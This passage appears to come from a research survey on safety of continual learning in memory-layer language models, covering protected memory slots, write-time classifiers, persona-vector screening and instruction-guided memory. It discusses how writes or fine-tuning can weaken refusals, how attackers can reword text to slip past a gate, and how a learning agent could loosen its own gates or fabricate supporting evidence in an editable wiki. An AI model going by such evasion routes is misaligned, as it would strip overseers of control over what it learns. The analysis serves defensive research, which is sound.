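4. Before each write, remove the protected slots from the ranking, then choose the top t of the remaining slots by TF-IDF.
5. After the write, compare the table with the previous copy to confirm that no protected slot changed, then test the model on the conversations again.

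Adding refusals to the background corpus would give weaker protection than the fourth step, which removes protected slots altogether. Suppose 50 of 1,000 background batches contain refusals, and the model reads a certain slot in all 50 and in no others. The slot's multiplier is then ln(1001/51), or about 3.0, compared with 6.9 for a slot that never appears. A new document that uses the slot heavily could still push it into the top t.

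A penalty on changes to common entries, like the one in Cai and colleagues' method, is a softer form of protection. Removing it lowered the average of their three editing scores by only 0.5 points on CounterFact and 0.7 on ZsRE, two tests of edited facts that don't cover behaviour.

The hardest choice is how many slots to protect. A strict version would protect every slot that the model reads even once in the safety conversations. This would guarantee that, given the same text, the model processes these conversations exactly as before, because every value it reads would be the same. But 2,000 conversations of 250 tokens make 64 million reads, an average of 64 for each slot in a table of a million. Real reads are uneven, so some slots would remain free, but perhaps too few for the model to learn much. Protecting only the slots that are read more often would leave more room for learning but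 lose the guarantee.

Strict protection would be easier in a table without learned keys. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a technical report, describes a model with two Engram modules. Each module looks up phrases of two, three and four tokens, using eight tables of about 16 million rows for each length. The model therefore reads 48 rows per token, out of roughly 770 million. The same 2,000 conversations could use at most 24 million rows, or about 3%, and the developer could list them without running the model. However, the guarantee would cover only those exact conversations, because the model would read different rows for a harmful request in different words, and some of those rows might have changed.

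A test of the proposal would also need a model with dispositions worth protecting. Lin and colleagues used a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to behave as an assistant, so their experiments could not have shown whether refusals survive.

### Why protected slots may not protect behaviour

TF-IDF selects distinctive slots, and instructions have distinctive slots as facts do. "The refund period is 30 days" and "Tell customers who ask for a refund that the period has ended" are both about refunds, so the model would probably read many of the same slots for both. The ranking would choose similar slots, and training would store a fact in the first case and a habit of lying to customers in the second. Many paraphrases of the instruction would make its slots stand out more clearly, as paraphrases do for facts.

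Lin and colleagues hope that later versions of the method will help agents write better code and learn from mistakes and feedback. If those versions succeed, slot selection allows changes in behaviour by design.

The ranking should do more to prevent a disposition that applies everywhere, such as flattering every user, than a habit limited to refunds or to one company's products. To instil the broad disposition, training would have to change slots that the model reads in most conversations, and the ranking protects those slots if the background corpus contains similar conversations. Training can instil the narrow habit without changing them.

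Even a protected slot can lose its influence, because the model adds its value to those of other slots. Suppose the model reads two slots when it processes a harmful request and, for simplicity, that each value is a single number. The model refuses if the weighted sum of the two values is positive and complies if it is negative.

| | Weight | Value before the write | Value after the write |
|---|---|---|---|
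| Protected slot | 0.73 | 4 | 4 |
| Unprotected slot | 0.27 | 0 | −12 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.92 | −0.32 |

The protected slot and its weight are the same as before, but the model now complies. The example represents each value as one number, while real values are long vectors that later layers transform. The simplification is reasonable because Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal vectors. A new value that points in the opposite direction could weaken refusals without changing anything the developer protected.

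Limiting the size of the values would help. If no unprotected value could fall below −4, the sum in the example would stay at 1.84 or higher. More generally, the lowest possible sum is:

```
w × f − (1 − w) × c

w = share of the weight that falls on protected slots
f = average push of the protected slots towards refusal
c = largest push away from refusal allowed for any other slot
```

If f and c are equal, the sum is certain to stay positive only when protected slots carry more than half the weight. A developer could measure the protected slots' share of the weight on the safety conversations. This share would be a better guide than the number of slots on the list to how well the slots protect a refusal.

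A changed slot can also affect a refusal if the model reads it earlier in the text. In Lin and colleagues' model, ten attention layers after the memory layer can pass its output from one token to another. The model might read a changed slot at a product name early in a request, and this could affect whether it refuses at the end. A developer who measures the protected share only where the refusal begins would miss this.

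### What happens when a memory table is switched off

Writes to a memory table would be less worrying if the table could affect only factual recall. The best evidence on this comes from DeepSeek's Engram. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* describes an experiment that blocked the table's output in a trained model and left everything else in place. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA falling furthest, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where a passage supplies the answer. Li found the same contrast in much smaller models, though the effect was about a tenth as large.

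Factual recall depends heavily on this table. The researchers focused on these two groups of tests because they lie at opposite extremes. A model trained with a table has never run without one, so turning it off causes disruption that makes scores on more mixed tasks hard to interpret. The paper gives no figures for reasoning or programming with the table off.

A different comparison in the paper suggests that the table affects those abilities too. The researchers trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on the same data, one of which had 5.7 billion of its parameters in an Engram table. The model with the table scored 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA, but 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 3.0 points higher on the programming test HumanEval. The researchers attribute this to the table looking up common phrases, which leaves the early layers with less to compute.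 By one measure of similarity, layer 5 of the model with the table corresponded to about layer 12 of the other. Writing to such a table could therefore affect more than the recall of facts.

Learned-key memory layers may be even less like a pure store of facts. A learned key responds to the model's internal state, which can reflect the topic, the tone or what the user seems to want, as well as the wording. A slot with such a key could be active in many conversations that share no particular phrase, which makes it a more plausible place for a disposition.

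None of the benchmarks in the Engram paper measures refusals, flattery or honesty. Repeating the experiment on a chat model would be an easy way to test whether its refusals depend on the table. If the model still refused with the table off, its refusals would not need the values stored there. Writes would still not be safe, because new values could counteract the refusals, as in the numerical example.

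### Where models store dispositions

Researchers have looked for dispositions in ordinary networks by pruning, or setting selected weights to zero and observing what changes. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers to estimate how much worse the model would predict those answers without that weight. They then set to zero the weights that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks.

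Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks (techniques for getting around refusals). Other abilities remained largely intact, though the models refused more often, including on some harmless financial questions. The same method could not isolate factual recall in these networks. As accuracy on TriviaQA fell, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion.

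Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, using training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples from one set, had it answer 1,000 further prompts, and used the answers to find the weights involved. They zeroed those weights in the original model before training it on the narrow data. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. In most cases, removing weights found with one training set also reduced misalignment after training on another. Removing random weights or the weights behind harmful answers did not have this effect.

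This gives some support to protecting slots, because it shows that a broad disposition can depend on a small, shared set of weights. However, those weights were in attention and feed-forward layers, which process every token, and nobody appears to have looked for a similar set in a memory table. Orgad and colleagues also found the weights using gradients on bad answers, while the proposal above counts slot reads during good answers, which might pick out quite different places. A closer adaptation would multiply each slot's value by its gradient on misaligned answers and protect the slots that matter most.

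Freezing those slots might still not be enough. After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful answers, fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, although some of the new answers had the form of harmful instructions without useful content. An earlier paper by Boyi Wei and colleagues, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), tested freezing more directly. They traced safety behaviour to less than 3% of a model's weights, then found that fine-tuning attacks that needed few resources still worked when they froze those weights. This discouraging result is the closest precedent for protected slots, although it concerns ordinary weights and deliberate attacks.

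A disposition can also fit into a very small change. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible kind, can produce emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of the phenomenon's robustness, uses the same kind of adapter on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. For an input x, such an adapter adds the vector b to a layer's output, scaled by a·x and a constant. This resembles a memory slot, with the vector a in place of the key and b in place of the value.

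The important difference is that the adapter acts on every token, while a slot acts only where its key is among the best matches. Training the adapter also adjusts a, whereas sparse memory fine-tuning leaves the keys fixed. Turner and colleagues' result therefore does not show that writing to a few slots would cause emergent misalignment, though it does show that a developer cannot rely on a write being small to prevent changes of behaviour.

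An October 2026 experiment used vectors that a model adds only in matching situations, which is closer to how a slot works. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) recorded how a statement such as "I can't stand jazz music" changed the internal vectors of two Qwen models. In later conversations on a similar subject, the system added the stored change back. About 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical to those without the memory.

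The models used facts stored in this way correctly and coherently in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. At higher strength, they often just repeated a word from the fact, as in "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" when asked for a dog's name. Broad preferences such as being vegetarian carried over somewhat better. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well replies fitted the preference, the memory raised the score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the preference was in the prompt.

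Even this effect was fragile. When Jumle doubled the strength, the main judge (another language model) rated 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's as incoherent. Jumle's preregistered claim about preferences failed because it required a clear gain at both strengths, although a majority vote of judges from other model families did find a gain at the higher strength.

Jumle's explanation is that a stored change is a fixed average. A preference shifts many answers in the same direction, so an average can capture part of it, but a fact matters in a different way for each question. Lin and colleagues successfully taught models facts through memory layers, so the failure on facts does not carry over to them. In a memory layer, each token reads its own mixture of many trained values, and later layers can process the result. The finding about preferences is more relevant,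 because a slot's value is also a fixed vector. If one such vector can shift replies on a whole subject, a set of trained slots probably can too.

*Safin-1* (Safin Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that memory can hold a disposition. The team's models keep a bank of internal states, and each token draws on the states that best match it. The team froze the language model, added one state to each layer that has memory, and trained only these added states, which it collectively calls the Safety State. The training data came from 1,915 conversations, about half of them harmful requests with safe answers and the rest harmless requests with helpful ones. For comparison, the team trained a LoRA adapter on the same data.

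| Model | Version | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average of four ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Before training | 6.65 | 8.6 | 71.6 |
| | Safety State | 3.84 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
| | LoRA | 5.33 | 13.6 | 69.1 |
| 35 billion parameters | Before training | 5.89 | 17.6 | 82.1 |
| | Safety State | 2.81 | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| | LoRA | 3.04 | 27.6 | 79.4 |

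Training the memory alone cut successful jailbreaks by about half in the larger model and by 42% in the smaller one. It also affected abilities the team had not meant to change. The larger model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 80.1 to 74.2. Restricting training to memory therefore did not prevent a change in disposition or a loss of ability.

The training here made the models safer, but the same procedure could presumably teach a harmful disposition, since nothing in the design limits it to good ones. But the memory in *Safin-1* differs from a table of slots, because each state is a whole matrix and the Safety State is available to every token in every conversation. Sparse memory fine-tuning would direct a write towards slots that the model reads much less often. Training a memory-layer model on the harmful-advice data that Orgad and colleagues used, with and without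 protected slots, could test whether that is enough to keep a disposition narrow.

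## How would a classifier decide what may be written?

The rule for choosing slots can't separate a fact about refunds from an instruction to mislead customers about them, so enforcing a facts-only policy depends on the write-time gate. Nobody appears to have built such a gate for a memory layer. The closest working systems control which notes an AI agent may save as text and reread later.

### From a document to a decision

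A gate for a memory layer could work in five steps:

1. Split the document into claims that each make one point. Replace words such as "she" or "last Monday" with names and dates, so that each claim makes sense on its own.
2. Sort each claim as a fact, an instruction, a preference, a value judgement or a procedure.
3. Check the facts against sources the developer trusts, and record which source supports each one.
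4. Accept the claim, rewrite it, hold it for a person to review, or reject it.
5. Generate the paraphrases for training and put them through the same checks.

For example, a supplier's email might contain these four sentences:

| Sentence | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "We moved to 12 Mill Road on Monday." | Fact | Accept with the full date, if the company register shows the new address |
| "From now on, pay our invoices without a purchase order." | Instruction | Reject |
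| "Our new filters are the best on the market." | Value judgement | Reject, or rewrite as a report of what the supplier says |
| "To reset the pump, hold the red button for ten seconds." | Procedure | Hold for review |

*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for text notes that covers part of this sequence. The system splits a conversation into pieces of information and scores each one for likely usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of content. It admits a piece if the weighted sum of its scores reaches a threshold. In tests on new conversations, the system admitted 97% of the pieces worth keeping, but only 42% of what it admitted was worth keeping.

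The score for content type mattered most. Removing it lowered a combined measure of the two percentages from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing any other score lowered it by less than 0.03. This is encouraging for a gate that sorts by type, but the system gives high scores to stable preferences, which a facts-only rule would mostly keep out. A developer would therefore have to change the scoring.

The system also checks support only by comparing a note's wording with the conversation. This catches details that the model invented, but an accurate note of a user's false statement still gets the highest score. A gate that allowed only facts would need to check notes against outside sources.

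One simple substitute is the reputation of whoever supplied the material. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test of this with 50 stored items, 10 correct and 40 misleading. The gate kept all the correct items and two to four of the misleading ones, and the accuracy of the model's answers rose from 13% to 100%. The remaining errors did no measurable harm, because the model could read them next to a majority of correct items. Such errors would probably do more harm in a memory layer, since the model can no longer read the original items when it answers.

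Rewriting can introduce errors. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, studied how models turn conversations into short notes. "I am working at Corvida" can become "The user works at Corvida", which drops the hint that the job may be temporary. This kind of loss occurred in 210 of 381 matched pairs of statements, and the opposite change never did. When one model read the notes, it acted without asking the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Other models showed a smaller gap, no gap or the reverse.

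Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own wording. In a memory layer, the developer could keep that wording in a log, but the model would learn only from the training text. Training uses many paraphrases of each statement, and a mistake in the rewritten version could spread to all of them, so the gate should also check the paraphrases.

### Why the classes blur

Sorting is difficult because a sentence can state a fact and also influence behaviour. Whether a sentence makes a factual claim, whether the claim is true, and whether learning it would change the model's behaviour are separate questions, as these examples show:

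| Sentence | Factual claim? | True? | Likely effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Leeds office has moved to York." | Yes | Yes, if a register confirms it | The model gives the new address |
| The same sentence, when the office has not moved | Yes | No | The model gives a wrong address |
| "This customer prefers short answers." | Yes, about a person | Probably, if the customer said so | Shorter answers, perhaps for other customers too |
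| "Experts advise ignoring such warnings." | Yes, about what experts say | Depends on the experts and the warnings | The model may ignore warnings |
| "Always praise our products." | No | Does not apply | The model flatters the company |

The sentence about the customer is a fact, but the only reason to store it is to change how the model answers. A separate text profile would be a better place for it, because the developer could then limit it to that customer.

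The sentence about experts is harder. A fact-checker might find several experts who gave this advice and correctly mark the claim as true, but the model could still learn it as advice. Rewriting can narrow the claim to who said it, when, and about which warnings, as in "In March 2026, two engineers told colleagues to ignore certificate warnings on the test server". Procedures cause a similar problem, since the instruction "hold the red button for ten seconds" can be reworded as the statement "the pump resets after ten seconds", and a reader would still do the same thing.

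Language models often blur these classes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models in agents that write text notes for later conversations, phrasing the same claims as opinions, signed notes, facts about a situation or procedures. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had.

In one case, a user insisted that throwing away belongings is never right and asked for a method of keeping everything, called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as the user's preference. In a new conversation, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent recommended cataloguing every item using the same method.

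Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Part of this gap may exist because agents save claims they already find convincing. But saving itself seems to matter, because a strong instruction against it brought one model's rate back to the level of runs without a saved note. The results suggest that a gate should examine the original text, since the learner's summary may already have restated an opinion as fact.

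### Tests of a gate against sycophancy

In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that sorts memories in much this way. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user's beliefs against the evidence. They took their tests from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for cases in which an agent's stored memories lead it to favour the user's earlier views. The memories were text placed in the prompts of four small open models, so the models' weights did not change.

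A separate language model labelled each memory as a belief, a preference, a fact about the user or unclear. It also labelled the current question as calling for objective or personal information. Fixed rules then determined whether to keep the memory, drop it or rewrite it with a note saying, for example, that it records a belief.

The gate reduced sycophancy on questions of objective fact in all four models, and the reduction was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and judge. It also preserved most of the benefit of memory. With the gate, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% accuracy across the benchmark's five tasks, compared with 13.5% when the researchers removed all memories.

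The gate reduced sycophancy much less when a memory directly contradicted the evidence given to the model. In three of the models, sycophancy on this task was 96% to 100% without the gate and at least 80% with it. Rewriting every memory with a note on its status worked about as well overall as sorting them, so labelling beliefs as beliefs may account for much of the benefit.

The scores are uncertain. One judge found sycophancy in 7% of one set of answers, while another found it in 35% of the same set. One of the three judges was also the model that served as the gate, although Sharma and colleagues reported the other two judges' results as well.

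Sharma and colleagues' gate ran each time the model answered a question, so it could keep a preference for one question and drop it for the next. The decision would be harder for a memory layer, because a write-time gate has to decide once, before anyone knows what people will ask. When a label was unclear, Sharma and colleagues kept the memory. For a lasting change to the model, holding unclear cases for review would be safer.

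### How often text filters fail

Developers already use classifiers to find harmful text, and a gate could include one. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested two on several kinds of training data: Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, and OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt to score harm.

| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard (%) | Flagged by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
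| Bad medical advice | 75.8 | 95.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Good medical advice | 18.3 | 0 |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8 | 0 |
| False facts (highest of 14 datasets) | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Llama Guard reacted partly to the topic and flagged almost half of the sensible financial advice. Both classifiers passed nearly all the false facts, such as answers written as if Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. These answers contain nothing openly harmful, although fine-tuning on some of the datasets made models misaligned. A check against sources would catch these false answers, so a gate needs to check for truth as well as harm.

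Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when harmful material is rare. Suppose people and programs propose a million writes, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful writes (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful writes | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless writes | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

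Of the 10,940 writes that the gate blocks, only 950 (about 8.7%) are harmful, and the rest are false alarms. If a person reviews each blocked write for two minutes, the work takes about 365 hours. With so many false alarms, reviewers might start to approve writes without reading them closely.

The 50 harmful writes that pass could do more damage. If each one changes 500 different slots, together they change 25,000, or 2.5% of a million-slot table. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, about half of the blocked writes would be harmful, but the same 50 would still pass. Only higher recall or another check would reduce the number of harmful writes that pass.

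GPT-4o's score of zero on good advice looks much better than 1%, but it comes from only 800 examples. If the actual false positive rate were 0.3%, a test of that size would produce no false alarms about one time in eleven. At that rate, the gate would block about 3,000 harmless writes in a million. Developers would need far larger tests to measure how a gate performs at that scale.

Adding a second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes than the first. Out of 1,000 harmful writes, one filter with 95% recall would let through 50, and two independent ones would let through two or three. But both classifiers in the table missed nearly all the false facts, so multiplying their error rates would underestimate how many harmful writes get through.

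The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to get past the gate. An attacker whose text has a 5% chance of passing can reword it and try again. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is about 64%. A gate should therefore limit repeated submissions and compare new material with what it recently rejected.

### Predicting the effect on the model

Instead of judging only the text, a gate can estimate how training on it would change the model. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to do this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or dishonesty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to find one:

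1. Describe the trait in plain language.
2. Have a capable language model write pairs of instructions, in which one version encourages the trait and the other discourages it.
3. Let the target model answer questions under both versions. At each candidate layer, average its internal vectors over the words of each answer.
4. Subtract the mean for answers without the trait from the mean for answers that show it.
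5. Add the result to the model's internal vectors as it writes, and keep the layer where this changes the trait most.

To screen a training example, the developer compares the answer in the data with the answer the model would give now:

```
score = v · ( a(x, y) − a(x, y') )

v    = persona vector
x    = prompt in the training example
y    = answer in the training example
y'   = the model's own answer to x
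a    = average internal vector over the words of the answer
```

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the training answer gives (2, 3) and the model's own answer gives (1, 1). The difference is (1, 2), so the score is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and training on this answer should push the model towards the trait. If the training answer gave (1.2, 0.9) instead, the score would be 0.04, and training should barely change the trait. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training changes little when the data resemble what the model already does.

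Chen and colleagues reported that shifts along these vectors during fine-tuning correlated strongly with the traits the models later showed. According to the textbook, the score can also flag examples that ordinary content filters miss. In a later paper, *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such screening more fully. They mixed harmless and misaligned examples in equal parts, ranked them by several methods, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model.

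Removing these examples substantially reduced the bad trait. Training only on the top 10% to 20% could make a model worse than training on the whole mixture, which suggests that a small share of the examples causes much of the harm. The best method was Concept Influence, which the team developed. It uses gradients to estimate how training on an example would change the weights and so strengthen the trait.

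This accuracy requires more computing time. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the score above and 57 seconds for a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer. At those speeds, screening a million writes would take about 14 days, 39 hours and 16 hours respectively. The two faster methods worked well when the training data resembled the situations in which the trait appears, but became unreliable on mathematics problems with faulty solutions.

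The simplest version did well on real conversations from OpenAssistant. Training on all of them raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the method ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8. But ranking a whole dataset is easier than judging one proposed write, because a ranking needs no fixed threshold.

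A fixed threshold is hard to set because one that works for sports might be useless for mathematics. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored 20 datasets of wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Within each subject, worse answers scored higher for dishonesty. Across all 20 datasets, however, the dishonesty score had almost no correlation (0.05) with how misaligned a model became after training on them, although scores for some other traits correlated more strongly.

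The vectors also responded to falsehood without showing how much harm it would cause. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues presented the same false facts in two ways, one of which misaligned models more. Both scored higher than true versions on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their scores were too similar to show which was more harmful.

High scores can also be false alarms. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misaligned personas. They found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably misalign the models, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. A gate should therefore score the exact text used for training, including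 any paraphrases, because the source document may have a different effect.

Another weakness is that a gate can only detect traits the developer thought to include. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best sets of three traits for detecting misalignment had no trait in common across three models, so a developer would need to test the gate separately on each model.

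Most of these experiments used LoRA, whose effects are less local than those of a write to a memory layer. The scores could therefore overestimate the effect of a write, or miss an effect that appears only on certain topics. Until someone compares the scores with measured changes in a memory-layer model, they are better suited to choosing writes for human review than to accepting writes automatically.

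### Keeping the gate out of the learner's reach

A gate is of little use if the model it protects can change the gate. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) make this argument about self-modifying systems in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They want each modification to pass two gates, one checking that it maintains or improves the system's usefulness and the other checking that it leaves people able to correct the system later.

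If the system can edit the gates, it may loosen them whenever they block a change that would improve its results. A training process that rewards good results is enough to cause this, even without hostile intent. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the gates outside the system, for example through external approval, protected hardware or monitors the system cannot alter.

The case for this is based more on reasoning than on data. In a toy experiment, a classifier trained past a set limit gained about 12% less from a later correction than one that stopped at the limit. That difference was much smaller than the reported spread in the results, and the experiment did not include a gate that the learner could edit.

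The argument applies to memory layers even though the learner cannot rewrite its own code. Suppose the same model does the learning and the sorting, and the gate accepts a true statement that the finance team checks all its notices. The model may then examine that team's notices less carefully, so a harmless statement makes it easier for a false one to pass. A separate classifier with fixed weights would avoid this problem, but a model trained to follow instructions about what to store would not, because its own weights would do the sorting.

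The agent could also influence a separate gate indirectly. If the gate checks claims against an internal wiki that the agent can edit, the agent could create the evidence for its own claims. If the developer retrains the gate on its past decisions, harmful writes that passed would become examples of acceptable writes. The developer should keep the trusted sources read-only for the agent and test each new version of the gate on a fixed set of cases that the agent has never seen.

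Persona vectors make it harder to keep the classifier fully independent of the learner, because the scores depend on the learner's own internal vectors. If the developer computed the scores with a frozen copy of the released model, later writes could not influence them, but they would become less accurate as the deployed model learns. Using the current model would keep the scores up to date but let earlier writes affect them. A cautious developer could run both and send a reviewer any write that passes only one of the two checks.

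## Can a model be trained to store only what it is told to store?

A write-time gate accepts, rewrites or rejects text before the model learns from it. *Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) instead trains the model to do the filtering. Each document comes with a plain-language instruction, such as to memorise only the facts about countries, which the model has to follow while storing the document. This appears to be the closest existing test of a facts-only instruction. However, the model stores hidden vectors that it reads through attention, rather than using a memory layer with a table of keys and values, so the results don't carry over directly to memory layers.

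One of their examples is a medical practice that wants an assistant to learn from old phone calls. The calls show when nurses pass a patient to a doctor, which the assistant should learn, but they also mention outdated treatment protocols, which it should not. A gate that could only accept or reject a whole call would either lose the useful information or let in the outdated protocols.

### A memory made of hidden vectors

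Bennett and colleagues started from MemoryLLM (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). To store a text, the model processes it once and saves the last 256 hidden vectors at each layer. These vectors, called memory tokens, replace randomly chosen tokens in that layer's pool of 7,098.

| | Memory layer with sparse fine-tuning | MemoryLLM |
|---|---|---|
| How a write works | Training adjusts the values of selected slots | The model processes the text once and saves hidden vectors |
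| What a write replaces | The old values of those slots | Random vectors in every layer |
| What each token can read | The few slots whose keys match best | Every vector in the pool |

MemoryLLM therefore lacks the locality that makes memory layers attractive for safety. A stored vector can affect any answer, and no list of slots shows which subjects a write concerns. Writing also gradually removes older content. Each write replaces 3.6% of the pool, so only half of a document's vectors remain after about 19 further writes.

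The update follows a simple rule:

```
M_t = U(M_{t-1}, I_t, D_t)

M_t = memory after document t
I_t = learning instruction for document t
D_t = document t
U   = the update, computed by the language model
```

Earlier neural memories are the special case in which the instruction never changes. After training, the model's weights stay fixed and only the memory M changes. Because U takes the old memory as an input, what the model stored earlier can also influence how it handles the next document.

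### Training on wanted and unwanted content

To teach the model to follow instructions, Bennett and colleagues questioned it after each write about the current document and earlier ones. The training loss adds up its errors:

```
loss = sum over t, and over all (q, y) in Q_t, of −ln p(y | q, M_t)

Q_t = questions asked after document t
q   = a question
y   = its correct answer
```

A correct answer adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

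The questions cover both what the model should have learned and what it should have ignored. For example, a document might contain the false statements "Angola is located in Antarctica" and "Lady Gaga plays the violin", with an instruction to learn only facts about continents.

| Question | Correct answer | What the question checks |
|---|---|---|
| Where is Angola? | Antarctica | The model learned the wanted fact |
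| Where is Kenya? | Africa | A related fact did not change |
| What does Lady Gaga play? | The instrument she really plays | The model ignored the unwanted fact |

If the instruction had asked for facts about music, the violin would be the correct answer and the model should still place Angola in Africa. Bennett and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, so the model could not tell from the document alone which facts to keep. The training signal also runs back through the write, so training can change what the model stores as well as how it uses the memory. The researchers call the trained model Generalized Neural Memory (GNM).

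### Tests with facts, formats and refusals

The first benchmark uses false statements from CounterFact, so a model that gives the new answer must have learned it from the document. Bennett and colleagues sorted about 21,500 statements into 16 categories and kept four categories, including continents and religion, out of training. They trained the model on sequences of four documents and tested it on 216 sequences of ten. In the tests, every instruction about facts or refusals named a held-out category, so the model had never seen that instruction.

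Some instructions set how the model should answer later questions. A format instruction told the model to copy the document's layout in all its later answers and ignore the facts. A refusal instruction told it to learn everything except one category of facts and to reply "Sorry" to questions about that category. The training documents used JSON, YAML, CSV and TOML layouts, while the test documents used only XML.

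| Measure | What it counts | GNM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact accuracy | New answers given for facts the model should learn | 95.8 |
| Selectivity | Original answers kept for facts it should ignore | 77.4 |
| Specificity | Correct answers kept for related facts outside the document | 81.1 |
| Format accuracy | Answers in the requested format | 67.4 |
| Refusal recall | Facts it should refuse to discuss that it did refuse | 98.1 |

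The selectivity score counts how often the model gives the original answer, so each of the 22.6% of misses could be the false answer from the document, a different wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal. The model also missed 18.9% of the related facts, which were not in the document, so some of the selectivity misses may come from gaps in its knowledge or from general disturbance. To measure how many unwanted facts leaked into memory, one would have to count only the answers that match the ignored statement.

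GNM's selectivity fell to 51.1% when a single instruction told it to learn one category, refuse another and ignore the rest. The test used single documents and familiar categories, so only the combination of instructions was new. GNM learned all the wanted facts and refused 75.2% of those it should refuse. A version of Llama 3 trained on the same task, with the document and instruction in its prompt, did far worse at ignoring facts, with a selectivity of 4.0%. But a practical facts-only rule would also combine several conditions, and 51.1% is low for a safety measure.

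The test sequences contained no conflicting facts. The model performed poorly in a brief trial that included them, probably because MemoryLLM does not record the order of its writes. This is a serious limitation for continual learning, where much of the useful material updates earlier facts.

### Leaks of ignored preferences

The second benchmark measures leaks more directly. It builds on *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a dataset of 1,000 simulated people and their preferences. Bennett and colleagues wrote short conversations in which a person reveals two to five preferences, with an instruction to remember only those on one topic. Ten topics, including music and travel, never appeared in training. For each preference, the model then chose among four replies to a related request, one of which suited the preference.

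| | GNM (%) | Fine-tuned Llama 3 with everything in its prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the reply that suited a remembered preference | 93.6 | 91.5 |
| Chose the reply that suited an ignored preference (leak) | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Gave the same answer as without memory, for ignored preferences | 81.4 | 82.3 |

These scores are for the most recent conversation. They exclude questions on which either trained model would have picked the matching reply without any memory, because those answers don't show whether the model stored anything. This filter removed 39% of the evaluations across all stages of the test. Without it, the leak rates were 24.8% for GNM and 34.4% for the baseline, so GNM still leaked less, but the absolute figures depend heavily on the filter.

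With the filter, most of GNM's 6.1% may be chance rather than leakage. The model changed its answer on 18.6% of the questions about ignored preferences. If those changes were random, a third of them, or 6.2% of the questions, would switch to the matching reply. The same calculation gives 5.9% for the baseline, well below its actual 10.5%, so the ignored preferences seemed to influence that model. The calculation assumes that the three other replies are equally attractive, which may not be quite true.

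The advantage persisted when Bennett and colleagues trained each model six times with different random seeds. GNM's leak rate averaged 5.2% and the baseline's 8.5%, and GNM's worst run leaked less than the baseline's best. However, the baseline was better at leaving its answers unchanged (85.5% against 80.9%). GNM is therefore less likely to act on an ignored preference but slightly more likely to change its answer for no apparent reason.

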